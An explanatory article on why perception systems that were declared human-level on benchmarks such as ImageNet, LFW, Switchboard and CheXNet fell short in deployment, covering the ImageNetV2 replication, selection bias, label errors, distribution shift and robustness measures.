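# Why perception tasks declared solved on benchmarks kept failing in deployment

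## What did it mean to say that recognition was solved?

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence that turns images, sound and other sensor signals into descriptions, such as the name of an object in a photograph, the words in a telephone call, or the presence of pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Since about 2012 the leading systems have mostly been neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. Researchers score and compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed, shared sets of examples with reference answers.

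Between 2014 and 2017, several research groups reported that their systems had matched or beaten humans on benchmarks for faces, everyday objects, conversational speech and chest X-rays, and people began to call these problems solved. Many of these systems then did worse on newly collected photographs, at hospitals that had supplied none of their training data, and on public roads. The original scores were mostly sound, but they measured something narrower than many readers thought.

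### What a test score measures

To build a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, a team collects labelled examples and divides them into a training set and a test set. It tunes the program on the training set and uses the test set only to estimate accuracy. The separation matters because a large network can memorise its training examples, and a low error on memorised examples is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones.

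The team wants to know the true error, the probability that the classifier will be wrong about a new example. It can only compute the measured error, the fraction of test examples the classifier gets wrong. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the true error as R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], where f is the classifier, X an input, Y its correct label, and L a penalty, which for simple error counting is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. E is an average over the whole distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody can observe, so the measured error uses an average over n test examples instead.

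If the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future examples, and played no part in choosing the classifier, the measured error approaches the true error as the number of test examples, n, grows. The typical gap is about √(e(1−e)/n), where e is the error rate. For an error of 5%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.1 percentage points with 1,500 test images and ±0.14 with 100,000.

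A bigger test set does nothing for the condition about the distribution, however. Another 100,000 photographs from the same websites would give a sharper estimate of accuracy on photographs from those websites. Distribution shift is the name for a difference between the examples in a system's training and test sets and those it meets in use. Statisticians distinguish three standard kinds, according to what changes:

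- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, while the right label for any given input stays the same. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, the training photographs show a dog on grass, and the system later meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.
- **Label shift** is a change in the mix of labels, while each category looks as it did before. Half the X-rays in a test collection might show pneumonia, against one in a hundred at a screening clinic.
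- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label. One hospital might record a shadow on the lung as "infiltration" and another might record the same shadow as "pneumonia", because its radiologists also know that the patient has a fever.

Tamang and colleagues also count the appearance of new categories as a change in the relation between input and label. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" cannot correctly label an image of a fox.

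Simple arithmetic shows the effect of label shift. If a detector catches 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, nine in ten of its alarms are right where half the patients are ill. Where 1% are ill, only one in twelve is right, though the detector has not changed. The effect of covariate shift can't be calculated this way, because how a classifier handles the raincoat depends on what it learned from the pictures of dogs on grass, and its test score reveals little about that.

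### ImageNet and the human score

The best-known claim of human-level recognition came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs in 21,841 categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual contest using part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail. The classification task had 1,000 categories, roughly 1.2 million training images and 100,000 test images. The photographs came from Flickr and other image search engines, and each had one reference label. From 2011 the organisers hid the test labels, so entrants had to send their predictions to a server for scoring.

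Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose reference label is the system's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five. The contest came to rely on top-5 accuracy alone. A photograph labelled "dog" may also show a sofa and a lamp, and the organisers did not want to penalise a system for naming things that were there. Their stated aim was to estimate the content of photographs "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation", or search and tagging.

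The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, brought it down to 16.4%. GoogLeNet, Google's entry, reached 6.7% in 2014.

Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people did. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know that the right category was on the list, so the comparison relied on two annotators who had practised. One trained on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error rate of 5.1%. The other trained on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. The first annotator's score became the figure for "human-level performance" on ImageNet. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author who built the labelling interface, presents 5.1% on its web page as what "our best annotators" reached "after a lot of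 training".

In February 2015, the Microsoft Research paper *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance on the challenge. That is 0.16 percentage points below the better-practised annotator's 5.1%, a difference of two to three images in 1,500. A different random sample of 1,500 images could have moved the human figure by about a percentage point in either direction, so the data don't show which of the two was more accurate, though they do show that the machine was well ahead of the less-practised annotator. The 4.94% also came from combining six networks; the best single network had an error of 5.71%.

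GoogLeNet and the better human annotator had similar error totals but made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues found that about three fifths of the person's errors came from confusing similar breeds and species or forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet had little trouble with breeds. Its errors included failures on small or thin objects (21%), photographs altered by colour filters (13%), and drawings, toys or statues of the object (6%). The researchers attributed none of the person's errors to those three causes. A person could avoid many of the human errors by learning the list of dog breeds, while GoogLeNet's errors seem to reflect weaknesses in visual perception.

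In the paper, Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases people find trivial. Microsoft's announcement was bolder, saying that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people", though it added that this meant classifying the objects defined in the challenge. The human figure is still repeated without these qualifications. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives about 5% as the error of "a trained human" and calls the machines that beat it "super-human", although Shankar and colleagues had already compared the models with five trained labellers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020).

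By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, which left the benchmark little to measure, and the organisers ended the contest. Problems in vision remained. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), the page for the closing workshop, gave the focus as "unanswered questions and directions for the future" and listed robot vision among the remaining challenges.

### Faces, speech, X-rays and cars

The claim for faces came a year before the one for objects. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a set of face photographs taken in ordinary conditions, used to test whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, reported 97.35% accuracy, "closely approaching human-level performance". Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, then reported 98.52%, compared with 97.53% for humans, and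 stated that human-level performance "on LFW is surpassed". Both the title and the abstract specify LFW. Lu and Tang also warned that face verification methods may lose much of their accuracy when the distribution of images changes.

For speech, the declaration came in October 2016, when Xiong, Droppo and colleagues wrote in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system "has reached human parity". The test was a standard set of telephone recordings in two parts: Switchboard, where strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, where friends and relatives chat. To measure human error, the team added the recordings to a commercial transcription service's weekly workload without telling the transcribers. In the version revised in February 2017, the transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, against 5.8% and 11.0% for the system.

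This is a better human baseline than ImageNet's because it comes from people doing their normal job, but it also shows that "human level" means little without a description of the material. Human error nearly doubled from one kind of phone call to the other, and Xiong and colleagues themselves concluded that no single human figure was appropriate. The title of their paper mentions neither set of calls. Within five months, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) rejected the parity claim after a new measurement of human transcribers.

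In November 2017, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues announced in *CheXNet* a program that detected pneumonia from chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They compared it with four radiologists from Stanford University on 420 images from the same public collection as the training data. With no independent diagnosis to check against, they scored each radiologist and the program by agreement with the other four sets of labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found.

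The program scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference barely excluded zero, running from 0.005 to 0.084, and one of the four radiologists scored 0.442, above the program. All the scores were low, which reflects how much experts disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray. The program and the radiologists also worked from a single frontal image without the patient's history, although Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a view from the side. The experiment is evidence that the program agreed with four radiologists somewhat better than they agreed with one another on average, under conditions unlike those of a clinic.

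In an on-stage conversation at an Nvidia conference in March 2015, Elon Musk said of autonomous driving, "I view it as a solved problem", and compared such cars with lifts that no longer need an operator. But he made an exception for city driving at about 10 to 50 miles per hour, where hazards such as children at play are hard to anticipate. Such driving is a large part of ordinary driving. The headline of Berman's (2015) report, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk and Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang declare self-driving cars...*, attributes the word "solved" to both executives, but in Berman's account only Musk used it.

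Musk's declaration is the only one of these that uses the word "solved", and the only one with no test score behind it. The researchers claimed human-level performance or better, but differed in how closely they tied the claim to a test. Lu and Tang, like He and colleagues, named the benchmark in the claim itself. The speech and X-ray papers stated the broad claim first, and its limits appear only in the description of the experiment.

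### Three claims in one word

"Solved" can mean that a system makes few errors on a given test, or fewer than a person does. Anyone with the test and the system can check this by running the test again. Honest disputes about it are usually about the human error rate.

"Solved" can also mean that the ability is general, so that the system recognises objects, faces or pneumonia wherever they appear. A score on a single dataset cannot establish that. Evidence for it has to come from other cameras, hospitals, speakers and streets, and even then it supports the claim only for the kinds of variation included in the examples.

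In practical settings, people who call recognition solved often mean that a system is fit for a particular use. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how common the difficult cases are, and whether and how quickly a person checks the output. A top-5 error of 5% is good enough for searching holiday photographs, because the user skims past the mistakes. A self-driving car has to act at once, so it can't rely on the right answer being somewhere among five guesses. Even general ability doesn't make a system fit for every use. A face verifier that kept its 98.52% accuracy everywhere would still get about 148 of every 10,000 comparisons wrong, which might be tolerable for sorting an album but not for deciding whom to arrest.

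The meaning can shift within a single paper. Lu and Tang introduce face verification as a technology for surveillance and access control, then report a result on pairs of photographs from LFW. Rajpurkar and colleagues report results on 420 frontal images and express the hope that "automation at the level of experts" will widen access to diagnosis where radiologists are scarce. Neither paper misrepresents its experiment, and it is reasonable to state a motive for the research. But a reader who remembers only the opening and the close will come away with a claim about practical use whose evidence is a benchmark score.

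The weakest claim to generality is that a classifier will keep its score on new photographs collected the same way as the old ones. A low test error should guarantee at least this, provided that the collection method reproduces the original distribution and nobody has tuned the classifier to the old test.

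## Do ImageNet classifiers work on new images collected the same way?

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that guarantee in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second ImageNet test set. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as its documentation allowed, then ran existing models on the new photographs. All the models lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 percentage points. Later researchers traced much of the loss to an unintended statistical bias in how the team had selected the new images, and also found serious problems with ImageNet's own labels.

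### Building the test set a second time

ImageNet also has a validation set of 50,000 images, whose labels the contest organisers released. Recht and colleagues replicated this set because most papers used it to develop and test their models. It was also more likely than the hidden test set to show the effects of overuse, since anyone could score a model on it as often as they liked.

The team took its candidate images from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and used only pictures uploaded in a similar period. Cars and mobile phones changed a good deal in the following decade, so newer photographs would have introduced an unintended difference.

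Search results contain many irrelevant pictures, so people have to remove them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one category and selected every picture that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues mixed original validation images into the grids, so the same workers provided selection frequencies for both old and new pictures.

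For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers then chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies had about the same distribution as those of the old pictures. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. They then looked through the chosen pictures and removed those with wrong labels. The final set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2.

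They tested more than 60 models on the new images, from a method that predates deep networks, through AlexNet, to the best systems of 2018. PNASNet, which had the highest top-1 accuracy on the old images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the same as the contest's best entry in 2013. The ranking hardly changed, however. PNASNet slipped from first to third, while ResNet-152, a widely used network from 2015, was 21st on both sets and AlexNet was 64th on both.

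### Overused test set or different images?

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts. Write S for the old test set and D for the distribution it came from, S′ and D′ for their new counterparts, and L for the model's error:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The last bracket is sampling error, the random variation that comes from which 10,000 images the team drew. With that many images, it is at most about one point either way, far too little to explain an 11-point drop. The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, measures how much test scores are inflated because researchers repeatedly chose or tuned models on the same test set, a problem called adaptive overfitting. The middle bracket, the distribution gap, covers any systematic difference between the old and new images.

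For a single model nobody can separate adaptivity from distribution, because L(D) is unobservable. A whole line of models gives more to go on. On ImageNet the scores fall close to a straight line:

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images and 67.0% on the new ones. The line gives a score of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new images.

The slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting should produce a slope below 1. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same validation images, so more of their score should come from fitting those images and be lost on new ones. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new. If much of that lead had come from adapting to the old images, it would have shrunk on the new ones.

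The team repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories. It is cheap to experiment on, so it has probably had even more tuning than ImageNet. On 2,000 new images the models lost between 3 and 15 points, and the slope was steeper still, at 1.69. The small size of the dataset let the researchers try out other explanations:

- About 8% of the old test images were near-duplicates of training images, which could account for at most one point of the drop.
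- Retuning one network's settings raised its score on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data lifted a network from 84.9% to 85.4% at best on the other half.
- A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, barely better than a coin toss.

The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because uniformly harder images are enough to push it well above 1. Recht and colleagues model each image as having a difficulty and each classifier a skill, with the chance of a right answer equal to Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If all the images become harder by the same amount, a classifier near 100% accuracy loses fewer points than a middling one, because it has fewer borderline images to get wrong. On CIFAR-10, a shift of 0.45 on this scale lowers one classifier's predicted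 accuracy from 98.4% to 95.5% and another's from 85.6% to 73.0%. Their actual scores on the new images were 95.5% and 73.1%.

On ImageNet, a shift of 0.33 fits nearly as well, but it predicts 73.2% for PNASNet, a point above its real score. Adaptive overfitting could therefore account for about a point of the later models' drop, but nowhere near eleven. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their test would miss overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount. Ruling that out would take a second test set drawn at the same time as the first and left unused for years, and they knew of none for either dataset.

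### How the new images came out harder

The most likely remaining explanation was a difference in the images themselves. To see how much the cleaning step mattered, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, with different rules for using the workers' answers to choose images.

| Rule for choosing the ten images per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
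|---|---|---|
| Match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain Flickr photographs that the researchers had checked for wrong labels, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That difference is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. It is also puzzling that the matched set was harder than the original. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been no harder.

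*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the reason. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would accept a picture, and matching on that estimate introduces bias when the two pools differ.

Suppose every picture is either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would select it, or doubtful, meaning 60% would. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images, so suppose 800 of every 1,000 are clear, compared with 200 of every 1,000 in the raw Flickr pool. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers select a picture is about 19% if it is clear and 12% if it is doubtful. Out of 1,000 pictures from each source, that yields 155 clear and 24 doubtful ones from ImageNet, and 39 clear and 97 doubtful ones from Flickr. Both groups have a measured selection frequency of 80%, but the true average is 86% for the ImageNet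 group and 69% for the Flickr group.

Showing each picture to more workers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Engstrom and colleagues work through a simple case in which true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. ImageNet's frequencies follow Beta(α + 1, β) and Flickr's follow Beta(α, β). With n workers per picture, the matched set is a blend of the two curves, with weight n/(n + α + β) on ImageNet's and the rest on Flickr's. If α and β are both 2, the set is 71% ImageNet-like with ten workers and 91% with forty.

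Rechecking the same ten answers could not have revealed this, because the team had chosen the pictures based on those answers. Engstrom and colleagues compare the selection to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. Judged by those flips alone, the coins look rigged, and only new flips can show that they are fair.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new answers from 40 workers per picture. The old images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the 2019 measurements the new images had averaged two points higher than the old. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and screened their workers. But the bias also appears in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five of the 2019 workers per picture instead of ten, the models' average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

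To estimate how models would do on a properly matched set, they weighted the new images so that the two distributions of selection frequency agreed. Using the raw frequencies from 40 workers cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still somewhat noisy, which leaves a weaker form of the same bias. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The last figure depends on the curves they assumed, but even the simplest method attributes about half of the gap to selection frequency.

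The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 in their measurements to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens the argument based on it. Gains on the old images still carry over in full to the new ones, so there is no sign of heavy adaptive overfitting. But the gains on the new images are no longer larger than those on the old, a difference that had seemed to be evidence against such overfitting.

The models are still less accurate on the new images. A gap of less than five points in selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who accept an image's label, was enough to lower their accuracy by about eight points. Selection frequency also doesn't capture everything that makes an image hard to classify. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that categories with high selection frequencies are generally easier for a standard network, with clear exceptions. In a cluttered scene, for example,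 workers may readily agree that the labelled object is present while the network names a different one.

### Trained people on the same images

The new images might be harder for people as well as for models. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by a group that included all four of the Berkeley researchers, tested this with five people. It also dealt with images that show several objects, for which top-1 accuracy accepts only one label. Three of the five people marked each of the roughly 183,000 distinct answers that 72 models gave on about 40,000 old and new images as right or wrong. An answer then counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

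The five people prepared much more thoroughly than the 2014 annotators. They practised with feedback on up to 3,000 images, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories, and consulted an experienced kennel club member about the dog breeds. They labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, shuffled together so that they didn't know which were which. In the table below, ResNet-50 is an ordinary 2015-era network. FixRes, the best model in the comparison, was also trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

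| | All images: old | All images: new | Objects only: old | Objects only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

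On the full sets, each person's score changed by less than one point, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while all 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, 19 of which showed objects such as a cup or a nail. The five people also scored 3 to 9 points higher than models had in early 2015, when the first claim of superhuman performance appeared.

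One limit of the experiment is that all five people co-wrote the paper, and A, B and C had seen the test images during the earlier review, at least six months before. D and E had not, and their results show the same pattern. With 1,000 images per set, each person's change is uncertain by about two points either way. A small test with outsiders in the Berkeley team's CIFAR-10 study points in the same direction. Nine graduate students labelled the old and new images that were hardest for models, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones.

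Engstrom's result and the human comparison are compatible. The first explains how ImageNetV2 ended up harder than its makers intended, and the second shows that the extra difficulty affects models much more than trained people. A crowd worker glancing at 48 pictures may well reject an odd-looking specimen that a trained person with a guide and half a minute would label correctly.

The two papers' numbers can't be combined directly, because neither paper both corrects the labels and adjusts for selection frequency. If that adjustment shrank the models' loss of 5 to 8 points in the same proportion as it shrank the 11.7-point gap, only about two points would remain, and a sample of 1,000 images could hardly distinguish that from the people's results. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that faithfully repeating ImageNet's collection lowers accuracy by 11 points. It does still show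 that the models' accuracy depends heavily on how typical the pictures look, while trained people's accuracy hardly does. A single benchmark score doesn't reveal this difference.

### Errors in the reference labels

A score also depends on the labels being right. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and released the result as ReImageNet. Seven annotators trained by the team worked through groups of related categories. They drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight, with suggestions from several models on screen. They also rewrote category definitions that didn't fit the pictures. The "tiger cat" category, for instance, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

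About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. In roughly a third of those cases, or 3.8% of all images, the picture shows nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. In the rest, a different category is correct. One image in three has several valid labels, though that share depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Earlier relabelling projects found shares between 11% and 22%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to an early instruction to label every visible object.

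Because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a classifier that was always right by the new labels would match the old ones on at most 88% of images. In practice it would match fewer, since in a picture with several objects it would have to guess which one the old label names. EVA-02, one of the strongest classifiers trained on ImageNet, matches the old labels on 90.7% of images, so it must be giving the same wrong answer as ImageNet on at least 2.7% of them. The most likely reason is that the training labels contain similar mistakes and the model learned them.

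The new labels therefore help some models much more than others. When images with no valid category are excluded, EVA-02's accuracy rises only from 91.3% to 91.4%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images and depends less on ImageNet's training labels, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. Among images with one valid label, EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 97% to 81% where the old label was right, but trails it by 36% to 46% where the old label was wrong.

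*Are we done with ImageNet?*, an earlier relabelling project, found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller on its new labels than on the original ones. ImageNetV2 could not have revealed this because Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's labelling procedure when they collected new images, so a model that had learned the procedure's quirks would score higher on both sets. The evidence against adaptive overfitting concerns particular images and does not show how far models have adapted to ImageNet's labelling conventions.

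The new labels can change which model ranks higher when two are only a few points apart. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier version of these labels, covering 625 categories. On the old labels, EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, beat the largest version of SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures and their captions, by 85.3% to 84.1%. On the new labels, SigLIP 2 led by 87.1% to 86.5%. The top two places did not change. EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, fell from 13.7 points to 7.7.

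How a general-purpose model is asked to classify images can affect its accuracy more than which labels are used to score it. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% on the old labels when Kisel and colleagues gave it the list of 1,000 categories and counted any answer outside the list as wrong. It scored 62.0% when they let it answer freely and matched its words to the nearest category name. In a smaller test, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing among the reference label and three random alternatives, and 74.7% when choosing from the full list.

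Claims of human-level accuracy are especially vulnerable to label errors because they often rest on small differences. The 12% error rate doesn't apply directly to the 2015 result, which was measured on the hidden test images and allowed five guesses. But that result's lead of 0.16 points means little if even a modest share of the labels is wrong.

Even careful relabeling leaves a model's accuracy uncertain. On the 20,000 old images that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, EVA-02 scores 96.3% with their labels and 91.2% with ReImageNet's. That 5.1-point difference is larger than the 1.7-point gap between the best person and the best model on the old images in 2020.

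The new labels also come partly from models. Kisel and colleagues had annotators look again at difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and in about half of the cases the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. This probably made the labels more accurate, because the annotators did not know which suggestion came from the model, and they rejected it in the other half. But it makes the labels a less independent standard for comparing people with machines.

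### Label errors in newer test sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in the many other test sets built on ImageNet's categories, without relabelling the images. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, and kept only the images for which both predicted the same label. On the original validation images, this shared prediction was wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the set's own label 11.2% of the time. If the pair is equally reliable on both sets, the difference is due to wrong labels on 6.4% of the 6,801 ImageNetV2 images where the predictions matched, or about 436 images.

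Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, but it holds only if the pair is equally reliable. ImageNetV2 is harder for models, so some of the 436 are probably the models' own mistakes. They also write that newer test sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors, but the comparison can't show this for ImageNetV2, because the 4.7% baseline comes from corrected labels and ImageNet's uncorrected ones are wrong about 12% of the time. Label errors can't explain the whole drop on ImageNetV2, because models still lost 5 to 8 points after Shankar and colleagues checked the answers on both sets by hand.

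Label errors are a more serious problem in test sets built from images that models got wrong. A correct answer to a mislabelled image is scored as an error, so these sets collect mislabelled images along with hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on one such set, ImageNet-Hard. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of apparent errors were on images whose labels ReImageNet or a pair of judges had flagged as wrong.

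## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar kinds of images, and does more training data restore it?

The Berkeley team made ImageNetV2 as similar to ImageNet as it could. Deployed classifiers also have to handle objects seen from odd angles, blurred photographs and drawings, and researchers have built separate test sets from such images. A standard ResNet-50 network correctly classified 76% of ImageNet's validation images, but only about 35% of the images in two of these sets and fewer than 1% in a third. Adding more training images like those in ImageNet raises all of these scores together. Training on much broader collections helped more, and from 2021 models trained this way recovered a good part of the lost accuracy. For drawings, most of that recovery came from having drawings in the training data.

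### Four kinds of unfamiliar image

The test sets reuse ImageNet's categories, so researchers can score existing models without retraining them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separates natural shifts, which consist of unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which a program creates by altering an existing test set.

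ObjectNet tests classifiers on a natural shift. Crowd workers photographed everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Web photographs usually show a chair upright in a room, while ObjectNet might show one lying on its side on a bed, so a classifier gets little help from the usual pose or setting. But all three factors vary at once, so it's unclear from a low score which one caused the errors.

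ImageNet-C is a synthetic dataset made by applying common corruptions, such as blur, snow, fog, random noise and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths. The object, its pose and its label stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption.

ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions of objects from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It tests whether a model can recognise a category from its shape when the texture is simplified or missing. A related set, ImageNet-Sketch, contains black-and-white sketches.

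*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard ResNet-50 scored 35.8% on ObjectNet, 35.1% on ImageNet-R and 0.8% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A score is so low mostly because of how the photographs were selected. ViT-B/16, a standard network of a later design called a vision transformer, scored 50.6% on ImageNet-A, although it beat ResNet-50 by only eight points on ImageNet itself. Some of the gain on ImageNet-A may only reflect that the two designs make different mistakes.

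### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relation that Recht and colleagues found between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores also holds for many less familiar kinds of image. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They rescaled both axes with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹, because a straight line would otherwise run past the 0% and 100% limits on accuracy.

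On ImageNetV2, a straight line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on unfamiliar ones accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Such a line accounted for 98.4% on a satellite-image task with training pictures from 2002 to 2013 and test pictures from 2016 to 2018. When Miller and colleagues changed a model's settings, trained it for longer or gave it more images from the same source, it moved along the line but did not rise above it.

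A new method can therefore score higher on ObjectNet merely because it is better at ImageNet. To separate the two effects, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness in 2020. It is the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's original accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_orig(f))

Here f is the model and β is the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet-trained models. For ImageNetV2, β can be Recht and colleagues' line, 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a family of models OpenAI released in 2021, scores 59.9% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 1.11 × 59.9 − 20.2 = 46.3% on ImageNetV2. The model scores 52.6%, giving it an effective robustness of 6.3 points. The standard ResNet-50 scores 62.7% where the line predicts 64.3%, so its effective robustness is −1.6 points, but it is still ten points more accurate than CLIP's ResNet-50 on these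 images. Effective robustness measures accuracy relative to the line's prediction, so accuracy itself is the better guide for choosing a model for a known kind of image.

The line does not hold everywhere. On microscope images of breast tissue, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The line also breaks down for some synthetic corruptions, most clearly random noise. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it accounted for 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues offer a simple statistical model in which a shift can weaken the correlation by changing how the features vary together. This may explain the noise result, but a team can't use it to predict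 whether its own application will follow a line.

### Do ImageNet gains carry over to practical tasks?

Many teams fine-tune an ImageNet classifier before using it, meaning they train it further on their own images. If progress on ImageNet were progress in vision generally, networks that are more accurate on ImageNet should also give better results after fine-tuning.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* with 19 networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. They fine-tuned each network on six datasets that experts had collected for a practical purpose, searching for the best training settings each time. The table gives the slope of the fitted line for networks above 70% on ImageNet, with every task scored from 0 to 100.

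| Task | Points gained per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 |

The correlations behind these slopes are weak, so even the two larger slopes are uncertain. Across the full range of networks, starting from AlexNet, the trend was clearly upward, so the early gains did carry over, but later gains mostly did not.

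The eye-disease task, at least, still had plenty of room for improvement, so a performance ceiling does not explain its flat slope. Varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures added about 0.03 on the contest's measure of agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. With larger images and extra training data as well, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 0.890. The contest's winning entry, which combined several models, reached 0.936.

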